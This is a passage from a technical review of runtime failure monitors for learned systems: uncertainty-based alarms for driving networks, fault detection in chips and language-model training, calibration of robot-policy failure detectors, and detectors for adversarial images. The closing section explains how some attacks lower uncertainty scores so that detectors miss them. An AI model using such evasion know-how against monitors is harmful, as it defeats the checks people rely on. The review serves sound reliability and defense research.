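Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that the convolutional autoencoder may be more sensitive to anomalies in real pictures than in simulated ones, or that it was better suited to the sudden changes on the rover than to gradual changes in weather. In either case, an engineer who chose an autoencoder by its simulator results would have chosen the wrong one for the rover. Scores from the steering network are an obvious alternative. *Predicting safety misbehaviours in autonomous driving systems* reports that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles outperformed an autoencoder monitor in the same simulator.

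## Faults injected into models, chips and machines

A badly trained steering network can drive a simulated car off the road even in sunshine, when a monitor for unfamiliar weather has little to detect. To find out whether uncertainty scores reveal such defects, researchers inject faults. They deliberately damage a model, chip or machine and check whether the score rises.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared four kinds of monitor for driving networks, testing them in bad weather and on networks damaged by injected faults. It used the simulator and one of the networks, DAVE-2, from the SelfOracle study.

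### Driving networks damaged on purpose

Mutation testing comes from ordinary software engineering. Testers make copies of a program, called mutants, introduce a small bug into each, and see whether their tests detect it. The tool DeepCrime applies this idea to neural networks by introducing mistakes that developers really make, such as training on too little data or choosing poor training settings. The mutants in this study are driving networks that occasionally leave the road in normal sunshine.

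The test recordings contained 265 failures in three groups. The extreme-weather group had 21 one-lap simulations with rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, sometimes combined. The moderate group had 30 laps of milder rain, fog or snow, without strong changes in light. The third group contained the mutants' sunny laps.

Two of the monitors used the variance of several steering angles predicted for the same image, either from a deep ensemble or from Monte Carlo dropout. The third was SelfOracle's variational autoencoder. The fourth, ThirdEye, computed a score from changes in attention maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the image that most influence the steering network.

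Like SelfOracle, Grewal and colleagues set thresholds by fitting a gamma curve to scores from sunny driving with a healthy network. They tried five levels, from the 95th percentile to the 99.999th. Each score was the highest in a one-second window, so a single odd frame could raise an alarm. They fitted the curve to these same maxima, so the calibration matched how the monitor worked in use, unlike SelfOracle's original calibration.

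They then looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. At 30 miles an hour, the car travelled about 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier work in the simulator suggested was enough to avoid a failure.

The main measure was a version of the F-score that gives recall (1 minus the miss rate) more weight than precision (the share of alarms that are real):

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

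The weighting reflects that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, but it penalizes false alarms very little. In extreme weather, the best dropout monitor scored 71 out of 100 even though 78% of its alarms were false. A monitor that raised an alarm in every window would get the same score if a fifth of the windows came before failures.

The table shows averages over the three warning times.

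| Monitor | Percentile | Miss rate | Precision | F3, all groups | F3, extreme weather | F3, moderate weather | F3, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 99.9th | 6% | 96% | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 99.9th | 4% | 79% | 92 | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 99.9th | 6% | 78% | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 99th | 8% | 37% | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
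| SelfOracle | 99th | 21% | 60% | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye | 95th | 12% | 24% | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 |

Even the small ensemble did much better than the other monitors. It was also the fastest, at 2.5 milliseconds per image, because its networks ran in parallel. Dropout with 32 runs took 13.6 milliseconds and SelfOracle 12.8.

Precision doesn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms in normal driving. The paper is also inconsistent about where the normal windows came from. One passage counts false alarms on sunny laps, while another attributes the low precision to abnormal conditions. If the normal windows came from sunny laps, the results don't show how often the monitors would interrupt a car that was coping with rain. Such interruptions were SelfOracle's main weakness in its own test.

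### Choosing the level after the test

Dropout scored best at the 95th and 99th percentiles and did worse at stricter levels, while the ensembles did well at all five levels, probably because their scores rose further above normal before a failure. On the gamma curve from SelfOracle's example, the 95th percentile is about 1.5 times the average score and the 99.99th is about 2.3 times. A score that rises 70% above the average before a failure exceeds only the lower threshold, but one that reaches three times the average exceeds both.

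The table gives each monitor's results at the level that worked best for it on the test recordings, so all the scores are too optimistic. The ensembles and dropout probably benefited most. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each, whereas SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one configuration, already chosen in earlier papers.

The ensembles' lead probably doesn't depend on this advantage, since neither the level nor the number of networks made much difference. Dropout's one-point lead over SelfOracle may depend on it, and Grewal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

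### Why the image alone is not enough

SelfOracle did well in extreme weather and badly on the mutants because its score depends only on how unusual the image is. When a mutant starts steering wrongly, the camera still shows an ordinary sunny road, and the autoencoder reconstructs it well. The fault affects the image only after the car has gone off course.

The timing of the alarms fits this explanation. SelfOracle missed 18% of the mutants' failures one second before they happened, when the car was presumably close to the edge. It missed 51% two seconds before and 59% three seconds before. In extreme weather, where the image was strange long before the failure, it missed only 11% at three seconds.

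The ten-network ensemble missed 13% of the mutants' failures at three seconds. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and kept only those that could drive several laps without an error. They apparently ran these healthy networks on images recorded while the mutants were driving, so the experiment doesn't seem to have tested whether the score exposes the fault inside a mutant.

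If so, the ensemble detected the fault without using the faulty network, because its healthy networks predicted different steering angles from the positions where the faulty network had put the car. A small drift towards the verge may barely change the image but require a very different steering angle, which would explain why the ensemble detected it before the autoencoder did.

This is a useful way to monitor a car, but it requires networks that work properly. Networks trained on the same inadequate data may all make the same mistake.

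### Machine faults that the training data lacked

In factories and buildings, models often diagnose faults from sensor readings. Those readings may come from a fault that was not in the training data, or from a milder form of a known fault.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*, studied a large chiller, a machine that cools water for air conditioning. Earlier researchers had introduced faults such as refrigerant leaks and blocked tubes, each at four levels of severity. The networks were trained only on normal operation and the most severe faults. An ordinary network misdiagnosed all six of the mildest faults, often with high confidence, and classified four of them as normal.

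With dropout, the network could also list any condition whose probability varied a lot between runs. The list included the correct fault in all 12 cases at the two mildest levels. But for three of the mildest faults, it contained four of the seven possible conditions. The rule for including a condition also did not set a false alarm rate.

In a second chiller study, *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (2019), Jin, Tan and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on normal training data. Their score rises when the network assigns probability to a fault or when its dropout runs disagree, so a confident, correct diagnosis of a fault also raises the alarm. With a false alarm rate of about 6%, the ordinary dropout classifier missed 50% of faults at the mildest level, 30% at the second, 10% at the third and none at the most severe.

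It missed 87% of the data from an unknown type of fault, excess oil in the chiller. So for most of these readings, the network was confident that the machine was normal. As with the network that mistook dogs for trucks, the features that separated the known conditions were evidently little help in detecting the new one.

To reduce missed faults, the researchers trained the network to reconstruct normal readings as well as classify them, so that it had to keep information that classification alone would discard. The miss rate for excess oil dropped to 0.1%, with no increase in false alarms. For the mildest known faults it dropped only to 38%, probably because those readings resemble normal ones.

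### An outlier rule and a tuned threshold

Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) compared two thresholds in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, using vibration recordings from motor bearings in six conditions, one healthy and five faulty. They left each condition out of training in turn and tested whether the entropy of the model's average prediction was higher for the omitted condition than for the other five.

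The first threshold is a traditional rule for outliers. Q1 and Q3 are the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the known validation scores lie:

threshold = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

The second threshold is the one with the highest F1 on validation data. These data included examples of the fault left out of training, so the threshold was chosen with prior knowledge of that fault.

| Model | Miss rate, outlier rule | False alarm rate, outlier rule | Miss rate, F1 | False alarm rate, F1 |
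|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 28.6% | 9.0% | 32.6% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian network | 29.6% | 14.9% | 39.0% | 8.3% |
| Ensemble, one design | 6.1% | 14.6% | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Ensemble, two designs | 2.5% | 10.3% | 10.9% | 1.8% |

The Bayesian network draws its weights at random from learned distributions for each of its ten runs. Each ensemble has four members, and the better ensemble combines two designs.

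If the entropy scores followed a bell curve, the outlier rule would flag about 0.35% of known inputs. It flagged 9% to 15% because most scores were close to zero and a minority were much higher. For the better ensemble, the rule amounted to roughly a 90th-percentile threshold. Setting a percentile directly would have let the designer choose that level deliberately.

Tuning by F1 raised the threshold in every case here, whereas it often gave a very low one in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Only one example in six here came from the unknown condition, so false alarms greatly reduced precision. Real machines are faulty far less often than that, which would favour an even higher threshold.

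Each test input is a burst of vibration lasting about 43 milliseconds. A monitor that checked every burst would raise more than two false alarms a second on known conditions at a false alarm rate of 10.3%, and about one every two and a half seconds at 1.8%. A practical monitor would have to combine many bursts before alerting a technician.

The rates may also be too low. Each burst shares 312 of its 512 measurements with the next one. Jalayer and colleagues randomly split the bursts into training, validation and test sets, so most of the known test bursts overlapped with training bursts. A new recording would probably give higher scores.

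The two weaker models, dropout and the Bayesian network, were confidently wrong about some unknown conditions. When the unknown condition was a damaged ball in the bearing, the outlier rule missed 45% of the bursts with dropout and 53% with the Bayesian network, compared with 7% or less with the ensembles. When it was the healthy state, the rule missed 59% with both weaker models, which confidently diagnosed faults in a healthy machine.

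Jalayer and colleagues also added noise to the signals. Under the outlier rule, the better ensemble missed at most 13% of the noisy bursts when the noise had about three times the signal's power, and 41% to 52% when it had about a third. Dropout flagged only 18.5% of bursts with slight Gaussian noise, compared with 10% of clean bursts. The diagnosis may still be correct under slight noise, in which case a miss does no harm.

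### Damaged chips

A hardware fault can make a sound network give wrong answers to familiar inputs. A high score on a live input can come from either a faulty chip or an unusual input. Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing*, avoid this ambiguity by checking the chip with one stored test input. Their method is for memristive chips, which store a network's weights as electrical resistances.

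The monitor uses a test input that has been adjusted, without changing the network, until a healthy network's raw outputs are almost equal. Damage to the weights makes these outputs differ more. The monitor computes their standard deviation and raises an alarm if it exceeds the healthy network's by more than a small margin.

In simulations of ten networks, with 1,000 faulty runs for each setting, the monitor missed 0% to 3.2% of the runs with flipped bits. In further tests with even less damage, the miss rate reached 5% when accuracy fell by half a percentage point or less.

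The margin has to be small. In a test on one image classifier with disturbed weights, detection missed no runs at a margin of 0.40, 34% at 0.44, and 98% at 0.46. Because the input never changes, normal scores have no spread from which to take a percentile. The relevant variation is between healthy chips, or in one chip as its temperature changes. Ahmed and Tahoori measure success only on faulty runs, so their measure gives no false alarm rate for that variation.

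*EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025), by contrast, relies on live inputs. It is designed for chips that save energy by multiplying approximately. The network has several exits, each able to give an answer before the remaining layers run, and the system accepts the first answer with enough confidence. It checks the weights only if no exit gives such an answer. It then compares the weights in each layer with stored statistics, such as their mean, spread and share of zeros, and replaces suspicious weights with plausible values.

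This saves energy, but a fault that produces a confident wrong answer never triggers the check. The experiments don't show how often that happens, because they measure accuracy after repair instead of the share of faults detected. Khalil and Hoque faulted 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights at each of four places in a network by fixing bits at 1. One CIFAR-10 classifier was right on an average of 80% of images across these 12 settings, compared with about 63% for an ordinary network with the same faults.

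Accuracy was far below the average when the faults were in the first layer. With half of that layer's weights faulty, accuracy was 26%. A second classifier reached only 11%, about the same as random guessing, while the ordinary version of the same network reached 33%. Khalil and Hoque explain that errors in the first layer corrupt the basic features that all later layers use.

The paper also gives a theoretical limit on the error rate, which is 18.55% in its example of an important layer with half its weights faulty. But the formula, (1 − 0.7)⁴ + exp(−0.7²/(2 × 0.5)), comes to 62%, so the limit is much weaker than the paper suggests.

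### Bit flips in language models

The harm a flipped bit does depends largely on its position in the number. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a detector for flipped bits in language models and reports that the few flips the detector missed were mostly in the least significant bits. These missed flips made no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found a similar pattern during training in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They studied silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without an error message, by flipping bits during a small language model's matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had measurable effects.

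A formula in *TrainSDC* (2026), by Xia, Xu and colleagues, shows why. If the exponent's bits have positions j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, flipping bit j multiplies or divides the number by

2^(2^j)

Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes a number by a factor of 2, flipping the fourth by 256 and flipping the eighth by 2¹²⁸. A change from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, and a change from 1 to 0 shrinks it. The gradients that guide training are often tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0 and a flip is likely to enlarge them. Xia and colleagues therefore scale the gradients up during the calculation so that more flips shrink them, which is less harmful.

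Large errors are often easy to detect. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the overall size of the gradient was normally about 2, but some bit flips raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Other flips gradually moved the model's parameters away from those of a fault-free run without raising the loss, the measure of error that engineers usually watch.

Xia and colleagues found that the faults with the most obvious early effects did not always do the most lasting harm. They flipped bits at different points in two small language models during training and compared the loss with that of fault-free training. Many faults in the forward pass raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others, raised the loss only modestly at first but led to the largest difference from fault-free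 training at the end.

These faults are hard to detect later in the calculation because a softmax step and an addition dilute them. Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results. For most other faults in the forward pass, they use an alarm based on how much each block of the network amplifies its input:

gain = ln(typical size of output) − ln(typical size of input)

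Typical size here means the root mean square. Large training runs use many processors with identical copies of the model, so the monitor subtracts the median gain of the other processors. It then measures how far the result is from its recent median, in units of its recent spread, and raises an alarm if the largest deviation exceeds a threshold. It leaves the most extreme new value out of the history so that a fault doesn't immediately change what counts as normal.

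With all its protections enabled, the system kept the training of two models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, close to fault-free training and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

Altenbernd and colleagues did find a strong signal of some attention faults. Flips in the multiplication that appears to combine queries and keys raised its largest outputs to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. They measured these outputs before the softmax, whereas Xia and colleagues' alarm uses values from after it. An alarm before the softmax might therefore catch some faults that are almost invisible afterwards.

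## Robots with only a few successful runs to calibrate on

A robot has to complete a whole task to provide one example of success, whereas a motor bearing produces a burst of vibration many times a second. Many robots now learn by imitation. A neural network called the policy trains on recordings of a person operating the robot, then chooses the robot's movements. A monitor for such a policy may have only 10 or 20 successful runs for calibration, and the scores within each run are closely related.

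### Nineteen surgical runs

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a monitor on 19 successful runs per task, the minimum for a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%. The monitored policies controlled a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. The real robot pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube.

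The score comes from a world model, a network trained on successful demonstrations to learn how the camera image should change in response to the robot's commands. The network turns random noise into a prediction of the image a few steps ahead. To score a real image, the monitor runs this process backwards and squares the size of the resulting noise. Unexpected images usually score higher because they lead back to larger noise.

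Each run contributes one number to the calibration set, its highest score. With 19 runs and a tolerated rate of 0.05, the rank formula gives

k = ceil((19 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)) = 19

so the threshold is the largest of the 19 run maxima. If the runs are exchangeable, a new successful run exceeds it with probability 1/20.

This 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 19 runs, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, and the probability that it exceeds r is

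P(rate > r) = (1 − r)¹⁹

The true rate exceeds 10% only if none of the 19 calibration runs falls in the top 10% of normal run maxima, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The true rate has a 50% chance of being below 3.6% and a 1.4% chance of exceeding 20%. Each task has its own threshold, so if the four calibration sets are independent, the probability that at least one of the four monitors has a true rate above 10% is 44%.

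For small data sets like this one, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a different correction to the percentile. Alternatively, a designer can keep the largest run maximum as the threshold and record more runs. It takes 22 runs to be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 10%, and 45 runs to be 90% confident that it is at most 5%.

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on 80 new successful runs and 320 failed ones. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it raised false alarms in two successful runs (2.5%) and missed 14 failures (4.4%). On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. Both false alarms occurred in the ring task, which had 20 successful runs, too few to estimate the task's false-alarm rate precisely. A monitor that raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs would raise at least two in 26%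 of 20-run tests, and one that raises them in 10% of successful runs would raise none in 12% of those tests.

The low miss rate depends partly on which failures are counted. The monitor missed about 1% of the 230 failures that the researchers caused, for example by loosening the gripper or adding blood to the camera image. It missed 12% of the 90 failures that the policies produced on their own.

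With a fixed camera further away, the same procedure gave no false alarms but missed 54% of the failures. The choice of score mattered even more. When Huang and colleagues used the world model's uncertainty, measured by the spread of 16 predictions, the wrist-camera monitor missed 96% of failures. The predictions can agree with each other and still differ from what happens next. Using disagreement among three separately trained policies as the score reduced the share of missed failures to 68%.

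### One alarm ends the run

The monitor uses the maximum score from each run because an alarm at any moment interrupts the task. Even a low false alarm rate per time step adds up over a run, as it does over the frames of the simulated car. At ten independent decisions a second, a 1% false alarm rate per decision would interrupt 95% of successful 30-second runs.

The steps within a run are also not exchangeable, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* calibrates on whole runs too. Taking one number from each run requires only that the runs be exchangeable, but it reduces thousands of recorded scores to 19.

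A run's maximum score is also sensitive to a single noisy step. The safety filter in that paper therefore takes a high percentile of the scores within each run and applies the rank formula to these percentiles. This guarantees that, with a chosen probability, most steps of a new run stay below the threshold. That is enough for a filter that replaces a risky action with a safer one and lets the robot continue, but not for a monitor that stops the robot, because a single normal step above the threshold would cause a false alarm.

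Confusing the share of normal runs that raise an alarm with the share of normal time steps that do can make a sound calibration look wrong. The tolerated rate applies to runs, but *Robot-WATCHDOG* compares it with the rate for time steps. It describes a mismatch because, with a tolerated rate of 99%, only 10% to 15% of normal time steps raised alarms. Both figures would be correct if 99% of normal runs each had an alarm lasting an eighth of the run.

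### A threshold that follows the task

A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal score anywhere in the task, even if most of the task produces much lower scores. FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, uses a threshold that changes during the run. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups, A and B.
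2. For each time step t, compute the mean score μₜ over the runs in group A.
3. For each run j in group B, find the largest deviation above this mean: Dⱼ = max over t of (scoreⱼₜ − μₜ) / sₜ.
4. Let h be the 95th percentile of these deviations, and set the threshold at θₜ = μₜ + h × sₜ.

The number sₜ controls the width of the band between the mean and the threshold. It is either the same at every time step or larger at time steps where the scores in group A varied more. Step 3 takes the largest deviation in each run, so the tolerated rate still applies to whole runs.

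Suppose the mean score is 5 while a robot grips an object and 1 while it carries the object, and normal runs stay within 1.5 of the mean. A constant threshold has to be about 6.5 to avoid flagging normal grips, so it misses a score of 4 during carrying. A band that follows the mean has a threshold of 2.5 during carrying, so it flags that score.

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and most of the scores on two real tasks. In the real tasks, a two-armed robot either folded a towel or righted a fallen cup and wiped up the spill. The researchers also changed the conditions by moving the simulated camera 10 centimetres during the run and giving the real robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour.

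FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, using the best of its scores in each setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. At 76%, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 48%. These averages are optimistic because the best score was chosen after the test.

The band's clearest advantage was earlier alarms. Xu and colleagues tested it with STAC, an existing score that compares each new plan of action with the previous one and adds up the differences over the run. Replacing STAC's constant threshold with a band made alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task under normal conditions, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352, while a successful run took about 151 steps. Their measure of accuracy rose in five settings and fell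 in three.

A constant threshold suits STAC especially poorly because STAC's running total starts low in every run. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that running totals like this recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Their monitor, FIPER, adds up only recent scores. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones with a constant threshold, a band, and a separate percentile for each time step. Huang and colleagues also compared a constant threshold with a band.

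| Monitor | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, wrist camera | Constant | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Surgical robot, wrist camera | Band | 12.5% | 0% |
| Surgical robot, fixed camera | Constant | 53.8% | 0% |
| Surgical robot, fixed camera | Band | 49.4% | 5.0% |
| FIPER | Constant | 41% | 13% |
| FIPER | Band | 28% | 16% |
| FIPER | Separate percentile for each step | 9% | 35% |

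Neither the constant threshold nor the band was better in every case. The separate percentiles gave FIPER its lowest miss rate, but they limit the chance of a false alarm only at each step, and that chance grows over the many steps of a run.

FIPER's other false alarm rates were also higher than intended, since the figures are averages over tolerated rates from 1% to 10%. One likely reason is that the test included successful runs under unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train one of the scores and calibrate the thresholds, though they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

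A band needs more data than a constant threshold because some calibration runs are used to estimate its mean and the rest to set its width. With their faster type of policy, Xu and colleagues had more than 500 simulated runs for the width alone. On the real robot they had between 12 and 23, and several tests had fewer than the 19 needed to guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%. With 12 runs, even a width set by the largest deviation guarantees only a rate of 1/13, or 7.7%. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each real task, so a constant threshold could not guarantee a rate below 1/11, or 9.1%.

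One response is to tolerate more false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold at the 90th percentile of the run maxima, which requires only nine runs under the rank formula. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes calibrating on a random half of the available runs, repeating this 32 times and averaging the thresholds. Averaging makes the threshold less dependent on any single split but adds no new runs.

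### Using an old threshold under new conditions

The calibration runs may also come from the wrong conditions. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' original bands still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, they sometimes flagged almost every successful run with a changed towel. New bands reduced this problem but required successful runs under the new conditions. The researchers suggest that some of the flagged runs were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

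Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how widely one threshold can be applied. Vision-language-action models are large policies that choose actions based on written instructions and camera images. The monitor makes four copies of the model, each with small random changes to the weights, and uses the variance of the actions proposed by the copies and the original as its score.

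Lee and Har calibrated on 50 successful runs under the original conditions for each of four groups of ten simulated tasks. They took the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the second-largest of these values. They then used it unchanged in 6,000 test runs in which they moved the objects, altered the surroundings, or changed the objects' appearance. They kept the threshold constant throughout each run because such changes can make a robot faster or slower, so the same time step may no longer correspond to the same stage of the task.

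The guarantee still holds under the original conditions, where at most 5% of successful runs should raise an alarm on average. It doesn't limit false alarms after the change, or missed failures before or after it. Balanced accuracy averaged 76% over the 12 combinations of task group and change, ranging from 61% to 91%.

Some of the errors probably come from the threshold rather than the score. In the group with the longest tasks, the score had an AUROC of 0.852 when the objects were moved, but the threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 66.5%. If the maximum scores of successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold at that AUROC would give about 77%.

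Lee and Har also trained a real robot to put a green cup in a box, calibrated on 20 successful runs, and tested it with a black cup. Balanced accuracy was 82.5%. A rival score, which measures how unfamiliar the model's internal features are, reached 91%, although it had averaged only 63% in simulation.

The method depends on failure data more than its threshold suggests. Lee and Har used 20 successful runs and ten failures to decide how strongly to alter the weights of the real robot's model. The best strength was 0.1, compared with 0.6 in simulation. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real robot was 0.40, which is worse than chance.

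*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), however, reports that another monitor's scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks, which suggests that that monitor's thresholds carry over well. A designer would still need some successful runs of the new task to check this. Even a robot that never changes tasks can drift away from its calibration data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware and drifting sensors among the things that break exchangeability.

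### Unfamiliar but harmless

Some false alarms come from new things that don't affect the task, such as a person walking past in the background. To avoid these, FIPER raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain which action to take. With the band threshold, this rule gave a false alarm rate of 16% and a miss rate of 28%. When either condition was enough to raise an alarm, the false alarm rate was 82% and the miss rate was 2%.

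FIDeL, which Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) describe in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, instead uses a second model, a vision-language model, to check whether the anomaly matters. It first compares patches of the current image with stored demonstrations and finds the most similar moment. Each patch's threshold depends on that moment and on the patch's position, so the robot doesn't have to work at the same speed as in the demonstrations. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL passes the case to the vision-language model.

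The vision-language model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration, and a heat map of the suspicious areas. It classifies the anomaly as a failure or harmless. Because it can only cancel alarms, it can reduce false alarms but cannot detect a failure that the thresholds missed.

Rolland and colleagues measured the problem on a soldering robot. When they counted harmless anomalies as normal, the false alarm rate of the thresholds alone rose by 23 percentage points. With the second model, FIDeL had a false alarm rate of 25.2% and a miss rate of 14.2%. On BotFails, their collection of ten household and industrial tasks, FIDeL's accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher than that of earlier systems. The second model also dismissed a few real failures, and it takes enough computing time that frequent alarms would slow the monitor.

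These rates are per observation rather than per run. If a quarter of a robot's normal observations raised an alarm, a robot that stopped at the first alarm would seldom finish a task. FIDeL would need a run-level test, or a rule that waits for several alarms, before anyone could compare its false alarm rate with the surgical monitor's 2.5%.

The same three researchers later tested FIDeL against *Robot-WATCHDOG* on four of the BotFails tasks. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones. FIDeL scored 0.22, while the better of the new monitors, which tracks objects' relative positions, scored 0.68. The comparison averages over tolerated rates of 80% to 95%, far higher than anyone would normally choose, so FIDeL might do better at stricter settings. But a cup in the wrong place may change the image very little, and if FIDeL raises no alarm,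 the vision-language model never processes the image.

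## Adversarial images and hostile prompts

A crumpled towel or a foggy road confuses a model by accident, but an adversarial input comes from someone who wants the model to err and may also want the error to go unnoticed. Dang and colleagues included adversarial images among the nine threats in their tuning experiments, where they used examples of an attack to help set the threshold for it. Without such examples, a defender has to set the threshold using only harmless data, which works only if attacks raise the score.

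### Attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) argues that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier, if they lie outside the training distribution. In its experiments, the uncertainty from ten dropout runs helped distinguish adversarial images from normal ones, while an ordinary network was overconfident on the adversarial images.

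*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) detected adversarial images by combining dropout uncertainty with an estimate of how common an image's features are. This reached an AUROC of 0.9 or more in some cases, even when images with random noise counted as normal. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith, 2018) studied why disagreement between dropout runs seemed to work well for detecting these images. It also described ways dropout fails and proposed ensembles as an improvement.

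*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports an uncertainty of 0.222 for a clean image, and 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 for attacked images as the attack grew stronger. But some clean images that the network classified correctly also had fairly high uncertainty. A percentile threshold has to be higher than the uncertainty of most clean images, so the weakest attack might well have fallen below it.

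An attacker can also aim to make the network very sure of a wrong class. If this works, uncertainty scores based on maximum probability and entropy are lower than for many ordinary images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured this on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a standard attack that could change each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.37, 0.105 and 0.023 respectively, so the attacked images usually looked less uncertain than the clean ones.

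These figures limit what any percentile threshold could catch. AUROC is the average, over all attacked images, of the share of clean images that score lower. An attacked image above the 95th percentile contributes at least 0.95 to that average, so

share of attacked images caught ≤ AUROC / 0.95

The limits are 39%, 11% and 2.4%. Against the strongest version of the attack, the monitor would flag clean images at least twice as often as attacked ones.

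Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found the same effect in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. Three attacks that changed each pixel by at most one step lowered both its accuracy and its entropy on most of 16 image collections. Retraining made the uncertainty estimates more sensible under attack, but in one training setup it reduced average accuracy on clean images from 64% to 45%.

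An alarm for unusually low uncertainty would catch some of these attacks. But the designer would have to know that the attack lowers uncertainty, and the alarm would also flag the clearest normal images.

The network's internal features can reveal an attack that is not apparent from its output. In Kalita and Singh's experiment, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88. A score based on how far the features move when the image is slightly altered, such as by rotation or blurring, reached 0.89 to 0.94. These results are for an attack that was not designed to evade the detector, and attackers who know how the detector works have often defeated such scores.

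### Testing a batch of images at once

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test recent images in a batch rather than one at a time. Their monitor combines two statistics to compare the batch with a reference set of clean images, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

**Variance discrepancy** measures whether the batch's features are more or less spread out than the reference features. For two images with features u and v, let

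similarity = exp(−‖u − v‖² / c)

where c is a constant that sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of its pairs, and the statistic is

variance discrepancy = (V of the reference set − V of the batch)²

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the reference set and 0.45 in the batch, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and the discrepancy is 0.0225. Because the difference between spreads is squared, the statistic rises whether the batch's features are unusually similar or unusually varied.

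**Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** measures whether the features respond differently to noise. Adversarial images tend to lie near a boundary between classes, where small changes should have unusual effects. The calculation has three steps:

1. Make K copies of each image, usually 200, add different random noise to each copy, and compute the features f₁, …, f_K and their mean f̄.
2. Summarise how far and in which directions the features move in a covariance matrix, C = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (fₖ − f̄)(fₖ − f̄)ᵀ.
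3. Compare the matrices of the two sets. The statistic is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the batch, minus twice the average between them.

The result is close to zero when the two sets respond to noise in the same way.

To combine the statistics, Zhou and colleagues first estimate how both vary when they compare clean images with other clean images. With t for the pair of statistics and S for the covariance matrix of their normal variation, the combined score is

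T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t

This measures each statistic relative to its normal variation and avoids counting shared information twice.

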